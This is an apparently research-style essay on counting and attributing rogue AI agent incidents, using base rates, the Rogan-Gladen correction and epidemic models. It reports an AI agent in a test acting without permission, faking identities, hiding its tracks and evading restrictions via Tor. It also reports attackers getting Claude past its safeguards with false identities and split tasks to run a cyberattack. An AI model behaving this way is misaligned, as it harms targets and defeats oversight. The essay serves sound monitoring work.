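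People chose the targets and got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them. It stopped for approval before breaking in, before using some stolen passwords and before the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

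| Stage in Anthropic's examples | Claude's work | Human work | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In both examples, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time, but they made the final decision each time about whether to attack and what to steal. A campaign can therefore be "ninety percent autonomous" while people control every important step. GTG-1002's agents directed themselves for hours at a time but stayed under their operators' control throughout.

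Anthropic argues that Claude's speed proves it was working autonomously. At its peak, Claude made several requests per second, too many for a person to approve one by one. That is good evidence about the busiest periods, but it can't establish what percentage of the whole campaign was autonomous. Anthropic's public summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

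Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its findings. If they did much of that checking outside Claude, Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work could be too low.

Several security specialists doubted the account. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let other organisations search for the same intruder. The Stack quotes another consultant who described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

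Beaumont's objection is the most useful. With those indicators, possible victims could have checked their own logs, and the public would have had a second record of the attack. The victims' logs still could not have shown how often a person approved something, because only Anthropic and the attackers had the conversations with Claude. LeCun's remark concerns Anthropic's motives, which are a reason to want independent evidence, but the company was also admitting that its product had helped spies.

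TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of Phobos Group refused to believe attackers could make models do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's description of the false identities and divided tasks partly answers him, but outsiders can't test it without the actual prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human approvals, so the claimed level of autonomy no longer sounds far-fetched. But those agents ran on newer models with fewer safeguards, so their success is only weak evidence of what Claude did ten months earlier.

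### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

Computer criminals and intelligence services planted false evidence long before AI agents existed. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the network of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, as well as the IT company Atos, a supplier of ski-resort software and two ski-resort hotels, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. Investigators variously suspected Russia, China and North Korea, as Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reports.

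The Russian security company Kaspersky first concluded that the attack was the work of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. One reason was that the attack's file-erasing routine resembled an older Lazarus routine. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. On its research site, Securelist, Kaspersky described this as a weak link, partly because the Lazarus routine also renamed each file before deleting it.

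The more convincing sign was the "Rich header", a record of the development tools used to build a program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the one in earlier Lazarus malware. Kaspersky found no overlap with any other file in its collection, harmless or malicious, according to Security Affairs. Programmers rarely think about this header, which normally makes it a good fingerprint.

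Kaspersky's researchers then got administrator access to an infected hotel server in Pyeongchang county, as Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes. The evidence on site and the attack's apparent motive didn't fit Lazarus. The researchers rechecked the header by comparing each recorded feature with the program by hand. They found that the features did not match the code and concluded that someone had copied the header to incriminate Lazarus. Igor Soumenkov, one of the researchers, was the first to notice the problem.

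The forgery got past an automated comparison, but people detected it by comparing two parts of the same file. An impostor who copies one feature also has to change everything that normally goes with it. Similarly, when Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give false model names, the agents' wording usually still revealed the right model. Exposing a forgery clears the group that the evidence pointed to, but it doesn't identify the forger. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk said attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018), although his team had just shown how to avoid one mistake.

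### Ranking evidence by what it costs to fake

The header fooled Kaspersky's researchers at first because they had measured how often it occurred by chance, but the relevant risk was that somebody would plant it. The likelihood ratio can include both chance matches and planting. Suppose 90% of Lazarus programs have this header and one unrelated program in 10,000 has it by chance. The ratio is then 9,000. If one rival attacker in 20 would plant the header, about 5% of rivals' programs would have it, and the ratio falls to about 18. With even odds beforehand, the probability that Lazarus was responsible drops from 99.99% to about 95%.

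This puts a ceiling on what any sign can be worth:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ share of rival cases in which someone plants the sign

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that show it divided by the share of rival cases that show it. The first share can't exceed 1, so if impostors fake the sign in a tenth of rival cases, the ratio can't exceed 10. A large database of past cases doesn't raise this limit unless it includes impostors.

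Evidence should count roughly in proportion to how hard it is to fake, because less of it is likely to be fake when faking is hard. The potential gain from faking matters too. Hardly anyone would bother to fake a dull comment about spreadsheets, so its author's claim to be an agent may be believable without other evidence. The same claim needs better support when it comes with a manifesto that could make its author famous.

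The effort required also depends on what the impostor wants people to believe. Pretending that an agent exists is a different task from running a real agent and hiding the instructions you gave it. The table lists evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | Cost of pretending that an agent exists | Cost of hiding that an operator gave the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, apology or personality file | Minutes of typing | Minutes of typing |
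| Screenshot or shared transcript | Minutes of editing | Deleting a line |
| Machine-like prose | Access to a chatbot | Nothing, since the agent writes that way |
| Regular activity day and night | A short script | Nothing, since the agent works day and night |
| Posts from the agent's own account | Its login token | Nothing, since the operator has the token |
| File metadata, such as a header | Some skill and knowledge of what to copy | It shows nothing about orders |
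| Sensible replies within seconds to unforeseen events | Almost impossible without running a model | Nothing, if the order came earlier |
| Complete logs from the model provider | Help from an insider, or a break-in | The same, or a second provider that investigators don't know about |
| Matching records from independent parties | Altering all of them | Altering all of them |

Fast replies are good evidence that a person isn't typing, but they reveal little about whether an operator gave the order. This is why the 59 hours of activity nearly ruled out a person writing MJ Rathbun's posts by hand but left the operator's role open. A monitor who wants to know whether an operator gave an order needs records that the operator can't edit.

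Bollinger and colleagues' low rating for round-the-clock activity fits this order, but their high rating for user-published transcripts does not. Transcripts are easy to alter, and NDTV reports claims that some widely shared Moltbook screenshots were fabricated. Transcripts are still a good source of leads, especially in large numbers and where the person who shared them gained nothing. A single spectacular transcript should count for much less until the provider's log confirms it.

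The ranking can also change quickly. A login token is normally good evidence that a post came from a particular account, but anyone who found Moltbook's database could get its tokens. Chatbots have made a convincing personality easy to produce. Publishing a detection method makes the sign it relies on easier to fake, because impostors learn what to copy. An operator who read that Claude usually writes its opening declaration in capital letters could tell another model to do the same.

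### Agents posing as people

Agents can also pretend to be human. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted on the live internet without permission. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that the agent, which was trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project, researched the project's maintainers. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

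When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files through a file-transfer service, some containing harmful code. AISI had given the agents wide internet access and removed the safeguards that public models have, so the case shows what a model can do but is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents do it.

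A monitor who saw only the discussion might have counted the agent's false identities as separate people. Their agreement would be worthless as evidence, because one agent supplied all of it. An agent can add a fourth supporter with almost no effort, whereas a person running such a campaign has to write in several voices and remember what each one has said.

AISI first noticed the problem because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI could see this in the network traffic because it was running the test. The maintainer had only the accounts and the code, and caught the attack by examining the code, which would have been malicious whoever had written it.

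## How misclassified cases distort counts and growth rates

A monthly count of rogue agents can include thousands of classification errors, whereas a software maintainer who mistakes an agent's fake identities for real people makes only a few errors about one discussion. These errors can make the monthly total rise or stall for reasons unrelated to agents. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of a rare disease with an imperfect test, and most of their arithmetic applies here.

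### The observed count

Some flagged accounts are real cases and the rest are false alarms:

accounts flagged = sensitivity × rogue agents + (1 − specificity) × other accounts examined

The false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for the share of patients who test positive.

Imagine a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are rogue agents and the rest are human-operated bots. Some of the rogue agents may also lack an operator, but that doesn't affect the calculation. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%:

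0.8 × 100 + 0.001 × 999,900 = 80 + 999.9 ≈ 1,080

The monitor flags about 1,080 accounts, of which only 80, or 7.4%, are rogue agents.

Pinterest has the same base rate problem when it uses a language model to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such posts, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Rogue agents on the imaginary platform are a tenth as common as these posts, so about 93% of detections there are false.

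### False growth and hidden growth

The table compares the starting point with two changes that could happen over the next four months.

| | Accounts | Rogue agents | Real flags | False flags | All flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 | |
| Twice as many accounts | 2,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,080 | +93% |
| Twice as many rogue agents | 1,000,000 | 200 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,160 | +7% |

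If the platform doubles in size and all the new accounts are human-operated bots, the number of accounts classified as autonomous agents nearly doubles. A newspaper could then report a surge in rogue agents when there are still only 100 actual agents.

Monitors can distort counts and growth rates by checking more accounts. Vasiliauskaite, Antulov-Fantulin and Helbing (2022), in *On some fundamental challenges in monitoring epidemics*, simulated epidemics and the testing programmes that track them. When most tests go to people without symptoms, false positives can outnumber true ones, and the number of positives then rises with the number of tests. They warn of a "lock-in effect", in which a forecast of more cases leads to more testing, which finds more positives and raises the next forecast. The same could happen to a platform that checks twice as many accounts after a scare about agents.

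When the number of rogue agents doubles, the number of flags rises by only 7%. A careful analyst might dismiss that as noise, because the real increase is 80 flags, and chance would move the number of false alarms by about 60 in either direction if each month's errors were independent.

Suppose the number of rogue agents keeps doubling every four months while the number of bots stays the same. Correct flags will equal the 1,000 false ones after t months, where 80 × 2^(t/4) = 1,000. This gives t = 4 × log₂(12.5), or about 15 months, when there will be about 1,250 rogue agents.

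| Month | Rogue agents | All flags | Growth over the previous four months | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,080 | | |
| 4 | 200 | 1,160 | 7% | 39 months |
| 8 | 400 | 1,320 | 14% | 21 months |
| 12 | 800 | 1,639 | 24% | 13 months |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2,278 | 39% | 8 months |
| 20 | 3,200 | 3,557 | 56% | 6 months |
| 24 | 6,400 | 6,114 | 72% | 5 months |

The number of rogue agents grows at the same rate throughout, but the count seems to accelerate because the share of flags that are real changes. Someone looking at the count in month 24 might wrongly conclude that a new model released a year earlier had caused a surge in rogue agents.

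### Why observed growth is a weighted average

Call the real flags T, the false flags F and the total C, so that C = T + F. Over any period the total changes by ΔT + ΔF. Dividing by C gives the growth of the count:

ΔC ÷ C = (T ÷ C) × (ΔT ÷ T) + (F ÷ C) × (ΔF ÷ F)

The observed growth rate is therefore the average of the growth rates of real and false flags, weighted by each group's initial share of the total. Those shares are 7.4% and 92.6%, so doubling the rogue agents raises the total by about 7%, while doubling the bots raises it by about 93%.

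The weights shift towards whichever group grows faster, which is why the count in the second table speeds up. Virologists have to allow for this shift when a fast-spreading variant takes over. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* splits changes in a population's average growth rate into a part due to the changing mix of variants and a part due to changes in baseline growth. If bots multiply faster than rogue agents, the weights shift towards the bots, and the count becomes less informative about rogue agents every month.

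Pooling data from several platforms creates a similar distortion even when every case is real. Burghardt, Guo and Lerman (2022), in *Unequal impact and spatial aggregation distort COVID-19 growth rates*, found that infections grew faster in Los Angeles County as a whole than in most of its neighbourhoods, because a few hot spots dominated the total. In Italy, however, the national growth rate was lower than the regional rates. A pooled count of rogue agents could likewise reflect one busy site and be a poor guide to the typical one.

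### A published trend

Bollinger and colleagues cite 698 incidents from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which also reports a growth rate. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, used alarmed or scheming-related words, and included a screenshot or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded all but 183,420. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those that remained from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698.

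| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Incidents as a share of those posts | 0.2% | 0.6% | About 3 times |

More posts alone can't explain the rise. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false alarms, the same false alarm rate would have produced only about 111 in the last month, leaving more than 200 unexplained. If the false alarm rate stayed constant, real incidents probably grew more than 4.9 times. For instance, if 30 of the first month's incidents were false alarms, about 51 of the last month's would be too, and real incidents would have grown from 35 to about 268, or 7.6 times.

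But the error rate may not have stayed constant, and a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% would produce the whole trend. Moltbook and OpenClaw became famous during the period, so more people had reason to post dramatic screenshots, and jokers had more examples to imitate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the classifier to mark down memes, scams and doubtful claims, but they accept that some reports may be inauthentic. They report a p-value of about 5 in a trillion for the trend, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a change in error rates.

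The check of the classifier used too few posts to show whether false alarms are rare enough. Two experts scored 52 posts, and the model agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other, which is reassuring about borderline judgements. But even if all 52 posts had been harmless and the model had flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be almost 6%, many times higher than the rates that matter here.

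The top-scoring incident, with 8 out of 9, was MJ Rathbun's post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh gave a 25% probability that a person had ordered the post or was pretending to be the agent. Many of the lower-scoring cases are presumably at least as uncertain.

### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows a test's error rates can work backwards from the count to the number of real cases. Rogan and Gladen published the usual method in 1978. It rearranges the equation for the observed count, with shares instead of numbers:

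true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On the imaginary platform, the observed share is 0.00108. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 0.001 leaves 0.00008, and dividing by 0.799 gives 0.0001, or 100 rogue agents in a million accounts. The correction recovers the true number only because the specificity is exactly right.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated rogue agents |
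|---|---|
| 99.89% | −25 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.91% | 225 |
| 100% | 1,350 |

Assuming a specificity of 99.89% instead of 99.9% makes the estimate negative, because bots alone would then produce 1,100 flags and the monitor recorded only 1,080. Edwards and colleagues treat a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, and advise analysts to exclude those rates. Given the observed count, specificity on this platform can't be much below 99.89%.

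Many analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often reviewers make similar points about a paper, as does a study of antibody tests, *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This avoids an impossible estimate, but a reader may take the zero as evidence that there are no rogue agents. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which tracks the use of large AI models in half a million research papers, calculated growth rates from uncorrected counts because the expected number of false positives exceeded the total observed in a few groups of papers. This also avoids negative numbers, but it turns the growth rate back into a weighted average.

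Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. On the hypothetical platform, that rate is 93% of the measured share, so the correction is essential but very sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate.

Measuring specificity well enough takes many known cases. To measure it to within 0.01 percentage points, an analyst would need about 380,000 accounts known not to be rogue agents, and the estimated count could still be anywhere from −25 to 225. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for test errors reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with zero. About four fifths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) came from the test's specificity, which researchers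 had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

Monitors could estimate their tests' false alarm rates by running them on archived accounts from before AI agents existed, since these are known non-cases. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses a similar method for detectors of AI-written text, testing them on papers published between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used. But today's human-operated bots often post text from chatbots and run on newer scheduling tools, so they may trigger more false alarms than the old ones did. In that case, the estimate from archived accounts would be too low.

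Sensitivity matters less for this platform, because halving it would remove only 40 of 1,080 flags. It matters a great deal for Palisade's honeypot if its false alarms are negligible, because the corrected count is then the number of detections divided by the sensitivity. The correction fails when a test catches almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge that missed most faults, points out that a flag rate near zero then reveals nothing about the true rate.

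### Doubling times and reproduction numbers

A test that misses some cases can still give the right doubling time. If it always finds 80% of rogue agents and never raises a false alarm, its count doubles whenever the number of rogue agents doubles. But if the share it finds changes, the growth rate is distorted. For example, a test that improves from 40% to 80% sensitivity doubles its count even if the number of agents is constant. *Estimating epidemiologic dynamics from cross-sectional viral load distributions* warns that changes in testing policy make the standard estimates of growth misleading for this reason.

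Epidemiologists often ignore false positives in such calculations. *Epidemiological measures for assessing the dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2-outbreak*, a simulation of incomplete case-finding, describes this as reasonable for highly specific tests, but the disease must also be common enough. A specificity of 99.9% would be fine if one person in 20 were infected, but not if one account in 10,000 is a rogue agent.

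The reproduction number is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a September paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, apply it to agents. They want to explain how a rare deviation by one agent could become a collective failure such as the attack on Hugging Face. In their model, an agent's session (one run with its own memory of what has happened so far) is always in one of four states:

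- *Susceptible*: it has seen no prohibited plan.
- *Exposed*: it has received such a plan from another session but has not acted on it.
- *Infected*: it follows the plan and can pass it on.
- *Recovered*: it has corrected itself, or someone has isolated or reset it.

A session can also become infected without any contact, which the paper calls accidental mutation. The chance is small for each decision but adds up. If it is 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one such case in 100,000 independent decisions.

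In the simplest version of the model, the reproduction number R₀ is the number of sessions an infected session passes its plan to, multiplied by the share of them that adopt it. If R₀ is below 1, chains of infection die out, and their average size is 1 ÷ (1 − R₀) sessions, including the first. If R₀ is above 1, a single deviation can spread through much of the population.

False alarms can make a harmless situation look like an outbreak. Suppose each infected session passes its plan to 20 others and 4% adopt it. R₀ is then 0.8 and the average chain has 5 sessions. Now suppose a monitor's test catches every adoption but also wrongly flags 1% of the sessions that rejected the plan. The measured adoption rate is 4.96%, R₀ appears to be 0.99, and the predicted average chain has 125 sessions. If the test wrongly flags 2%, R₀ appears to be 1.18, which would mean an outbreak could keep growing.

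Analysts who can't see the contacts between sessions usually work back from growth. If exposed sessions adopt a plan quickly and every case comes from an earlier case, the model gives:

R₀ = 1 + growth rate × average time a case stays infected

On the imaginary platform, suppose a rogue agent stays active for two months on average.

| Over four months | True doubling time | Apparent doubling time | True R₀ | Apparent R₀ |
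|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents double | 4 months | 39 months | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Only the bots double | No growth | About 4 months | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The uncorrected count gets both situations wrong, and makes the stable one look more contagious than the growing one.

Even with a perfect count, the formula would mislead if new cases didn't come from old ones. If companies launch twice as many agents, twice as many may go wrong independently, and the increase would look like contagion in the formula. Wu and colleagues raise the same doubt about OpenAI's agents, whose gathering on one message board could be due to shared task instructions or independent discovery. They say that R₀ has to be estimated from deployments where researchers record who received what from whom, and they ask developers of defences to report false alarms at realistic rates of failure. That seems right, so nobody can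 yet give a credible R₀ for rogue agents.

### What differs from disease

People can deliberately change the error rates of a test for rogue agents, whereas those of a disease test depend mostly on chemistry and on who takes it. If 80 people pose as rogue agents well enough to trigger the test, the count on the imaginary platform rises from 1,080 to 1,160, as it would if the number of real agents had doubled. If the number of real agents does double, but their operators teach them to avoid half of the detections they would otherwise trigger, sensitivity falls to 40% and the count stays at 1,080.

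Agents can change the error rates too. False identities like those in the UK AI Security Institute's test could add people who don't exist to one count and remove a real agent from another. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't protect against this, because it uses error rates measured earlier. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, describes the correction as unbiased in large samples as long as the test's characteristics stay constant.

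Operators also decide which cases outsiders hear about. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute, whose agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, declined interview requests about the incident. Hospitals can also withhold information, but many countries require doctors to report certain diseases.

Late disclosure distorts trends even when it is honest. In September 2026, the public learned of the DSEwiki posts and OpenAI learned of the test-wallet incident, months after they happened. A chart that dates incidents by discovery would show a burst in September. A chart that dates them by occurrence would show too few in the latest months, because some incidents from those months have not been found yet.

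Counts also depend on what is treated as one case. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, about 700 agents or more than 17,000 logged events. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which draws on news reports, lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of nearly 700 cases as a single event (OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026)). An analyst who combined databases could count the same behaviour once, twice or hundreds of times.

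### Checking a sample against operators' records

The most useful remedy is to check a random sample of flagged accounts to find out what they are. If the monitor on the hypothetical platform checks 200 of the 1,080 flagged accounts and confirms 15, between about 4.6% and 12% of all flags are real, or 50 to 130 accounts. With a sensitivity of 80%, that implies roughly 60 to 160 rogue agents. This estimate is better than the one the correction gave after 380,000 checks, because the sample measures the share of real flags directly. Repeating the check each month would show whether a rise in the count came from real cases.

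Dobi and colleagues similarly treat a jump in Pinterest's figures as suspect. They label the same posts again and send the ones that influence the estimate most to human experts. They also relabel old samples when the rules or the model change, so that the change isn't mistaken for a trend.

A sample of flagged accounts doesn't show how many rogue agents the test missed. The imaginary test misses 20 among nearly 999,000 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. Pinterest reduces this problem by sampling high-risk posts more often and giving them less weight in the estimate. In production, this raised the share of rule-breaking posts in its samples by 6 to 11 times. Monitors could do the same with suspicious but unflagged accounts.

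Outsiders can confirm a case only if the operator shares its records, and operators with something to hide are the least likely to share them. Suppose operators answer for 150 of the 200 sampled accounts and the monitor confirms 11. The share of flags that are correct is 5.5% if none of the other 50 accounts is a rogue agent, and 30.5% if all of them are. A monitor who leaves out the missing 50 assumes that rogue agents are as common among them as among the other 150. The records operators do share may also contain errors, as OpenAI's altered transcripts did.

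A LessWrong post, *we should start looking for scheming in the wild*, proposes looking for scheming in ordinary use, both inside AI companies and among their customers, with methods that protect privacy. A similar arrangement could let an independent auditor confirm a sample of cases without publishing anyone's data, but the companies would still have to agree.

Jiang and Colditz argue in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) that incident reports can't provide rates without a defined population. They therefore enrolled 200 agents built on nine models, gave each the same 18 tasks, and logged every command. Agents went beyond their assigned folder or tried something prohibited in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%, and this rate barely changed as the agents gained experience. A human reviewer agreed with the automatic scoring on all 50 tasks in a random sample. Because the researchers knew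 the number of agents, extra attention or more users couldn't inflate the figure. The tasks took place in an artificial environment, so the 18% doesn't apply to agents in everyday use, but a monitor could measure the sensitivity of its tests by running them on such a group.

### Separate counts for the five questions

A single count of "rogue AI" combines answers to several questions, and those answers have different error rates. Five episodes from 2026 illustrate this: the attack on Hugging Face, the posts on DSEwiki, Tencent's fleet, OpenAI's use of the test wallet and MJ Rathbun's post. The table counts very likely answers as definite.

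| Question | Yes | Unclear | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software acting? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a language model choose the steps? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does a person steer during the run? | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Did the operator permit the action? | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Can an operator stop it? | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A headline about five rogue agents would be nearly right about whether they had permission, but it could mislead readers into thinking that nobody could stop them. The "unclear" column is also useful because a monitor who has to answer yes or no will guess at the unclear cases.

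Separate counts also make trends easier to interpret. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement, corrects it for each type of website and language, and separates changes within those groups from changes in their relative size. A monitor could apply the same method to scripts, supervised agents and self-directed agents. The total may rise only because one group has grown, without any change in how each group behaves.

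The cost is that each count is smaller and so more uncertain, especially for the questions that only operators' records can answer.

### Ranges instead of single figures

A range around an estimate is most useful when it includes uncertainty about error rates as well as chance. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of vibration alarms in industrial machinery, corrects each group of alarms with its own range of false alarm rates, 5% to 10% for alarms that are easy to judge and 15% to 30% for difficult ones. It then shows how the results change over a much wider range. Monitors of agents could use a low range of false alarm rates for accounts that act at superhuman speed and a higher one for accounts flagged by writing style.

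Growth rates need ranges even more than counts do. When rogue agents double on the imaginary platform, the analyst's estimate depends on the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimate before | Estimate after | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.895% | 37 | 137 | 3.7 times | 100 |
| 99.90% | 100 | 200 | 2 times | 100 |
| 99.91% | 225 | 325 | 1.4 times | 100 |

The growth rate varies widely, but the absolute increase is 100 each time, because an error in the false alarm rate shifts both estimates by the same amount and cancels out. An analyst who is unsure of the false alarm rate, but confident that it and the number of other accounts have not changed, should therefore publish the increase rather than the growth rate.

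Even large random surveys can give wide ranges for growth rates. England's COVID-19 survey tested random samples of the population, so changes in testing policy did not distort its results. One round in summer 2020 tested 162,619 people and produced an estimated doubling time of 14 days. According to *Resurgence of SARS-CoV-2*, the 95% interval ran from halving every 59 days to doubling every 6. Combining that round with the next narrowed the doubling time to between 14 and 23 days. Nobody has a random sample of that size for agents, so a doubling time for rogue agents published without a range is probably far more precise than its data allow.

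## False outbreaks and shifting counts in disease and cyber surveillance

An estimate's error range covers only the errors the analyst has thought of. Health agencies and security researchers have produced counts that were wrong for reasons they discovered later, sometimes after acting on the counts. The same mistakes could easily occur in counts of rogue agents.

### A hospital outbreak that cultures did not confirm

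In March 2006 a laboratory worker at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, a hospital in New Hampshire, went to the staff clinic after three weeks of coughing fits. A rapid test for the DNA of the whooping cough bacterium came back positive, and the hospital began looking for other cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later reconstructed the episode in *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis*.

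| By | Suspected cases | How the hospital found them |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 16 | Tests on people in the same laboratory |
| Early May | 34 | Ill staff elsewhere came forward |
| June | 134 | Screening of all staff, with tests for anyone who had symptoms |

The biggest jump came after the hospital started screening everyone, so much of it probably reflects the extra tests. The hospital also counted anyone with a positive or unclear test as a case, even without a cough, the main symptom of whooping cough. Investigators interviewed 120 of the 134 people, and 25 said they had never coughed.

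The definitive test is a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a swab. It takes 7 to 14 days and, according to the CDC, catches at most 56% of real cases early in the illness and fewer later on. The hospital sent 192 specimens for culture, and none grew the bacterium.

Only 27 of the 134 suspected cases had a specimen cultured, but that was enough to expose the error. If all 27 patients had whooping cough and the culture caught only 15% of real cases, the chance of 27 negative results would still be about 1%. The cultures can't rule out a handful of real infections, but when the CDC retested 111 stored samples for two pieces of the bacterium's DNA instead of one, only one was positive for both.

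The rapid test was useful for its intended purpose. The hospital tested 978 people and got 98 positive or unclear results, so if nearly all of these were wrong, the false alarm rate was about 10% and the likelihood ratio was at most about 10. A positive result would then raise the probability of whooping cough to as much as 91% for a patient with classic symptoms and a 50% chance of having it, but to no more than about 9% for a nurse with a runny nose and a 1% chance.

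The hospital treated all 978 people and sent them home until their results came back. It also gave preventive antibiotics to 1,311 contacts and vaccinated 4,524 staff. Elizabeth Talbot, New Hampshire's deputy state epidemiologist, defended these decisions in Relias Media's *Cough and chaos*, arguing that a hospital has to act before the slow tests give a clear answer. That seems right. A platform can likewise suspend 134 accounts after a quick test, but it shouldn't report them as 134 rogue agents on that evidence alone.

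The CDC recommends culturing samples from at least some patients early in a suspected outbreak, partly because antibiotics make the bacterium harder to grow. For agents, the closest thing to a culture is the operator's own record of the run. Responders to an agent incident can also destroy the evidence they need, as OpenAI's staff did when they unknowingly erased their agents' first message board.

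The rapid test may also have distorted the national trend. Reported whooping cough cases in the United States tripled between 2001 and 2005, to 25,616. Between 1997 and 2005, the share of confirmed cases that rested on the rapid test rose from 12% to 44%, while the number confirmed by culture stayed about the same. Infections may still have increased, because adults often see a doctor late, when cultures tend to fail, and the CDC also lists fading immunity from vaccines as a possible cause of the rise. But the rise in the counts depended heavily on which test doctors used. People who monitor agents should therefore keep running their old detector for a while after they adopt a better one.

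### A wider definition of AIDS

In January 1993 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS for adults and adolescents. Before then, a person with HIV generally counted as an AIDS case only after developing one of a list of illnesses. The new definition added three illnesses to the list and, more importantly, included anyone with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below a set level. People usually reach that level before they develop the illnesses.

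Health departments reported 103,500 AIDS cases in 1993, up from 49,016 in 1992, according to *Impact of the expanded AIDS surveillance case definition* (1994). The number of cases that met the old definition fell slightly.

In *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*, the CDC looked for the underlying trend by estimating when each person reported only because of a low CD4 count would develop one of the illnesses in the old definition. It then counted each person at that later date. The median delay was 19 months.

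| | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported during the year | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Estimated cases on a consistent definition, by date of illness | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |

The new definition also created a false decline. The number of cases reported by health departments fell from 36,290 in the first quarter of 1993, when many people who already had low CD4 counts entered the statistics at once, to 18,360 in the fourth. On the consistent measure, there were about 15,000 cases in every quarter.

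The change gave the CDC a better picture of how many people were seriously ill with HIV, but the old and new figures weren't comparable without the extra work.

A count of rogue AI could jump in the same way if monitors changed what they counted. Of the five episodes from 2026 compared earlier, none involved an agent that its operator couldn't stop, but in four the agents did something their operator had not permitted. A monitor that switched from counting agents their operators couldn't stop to counting unauthorised actions would go from zero cases to four for the same episodes.

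OpenAI's promised reporting framework could have a larger effect. If AI companies start reporting under a common standard, their first reports may include months of old incidents. The count would then fall as the backlog cleared, and companies might credit the fall to better safeguards. Dating each incident by when it happened would remove part of this distortion, and counting under both the old and new definitions for a year would show how much of the change came from the new rules.

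### Google's flu estimates

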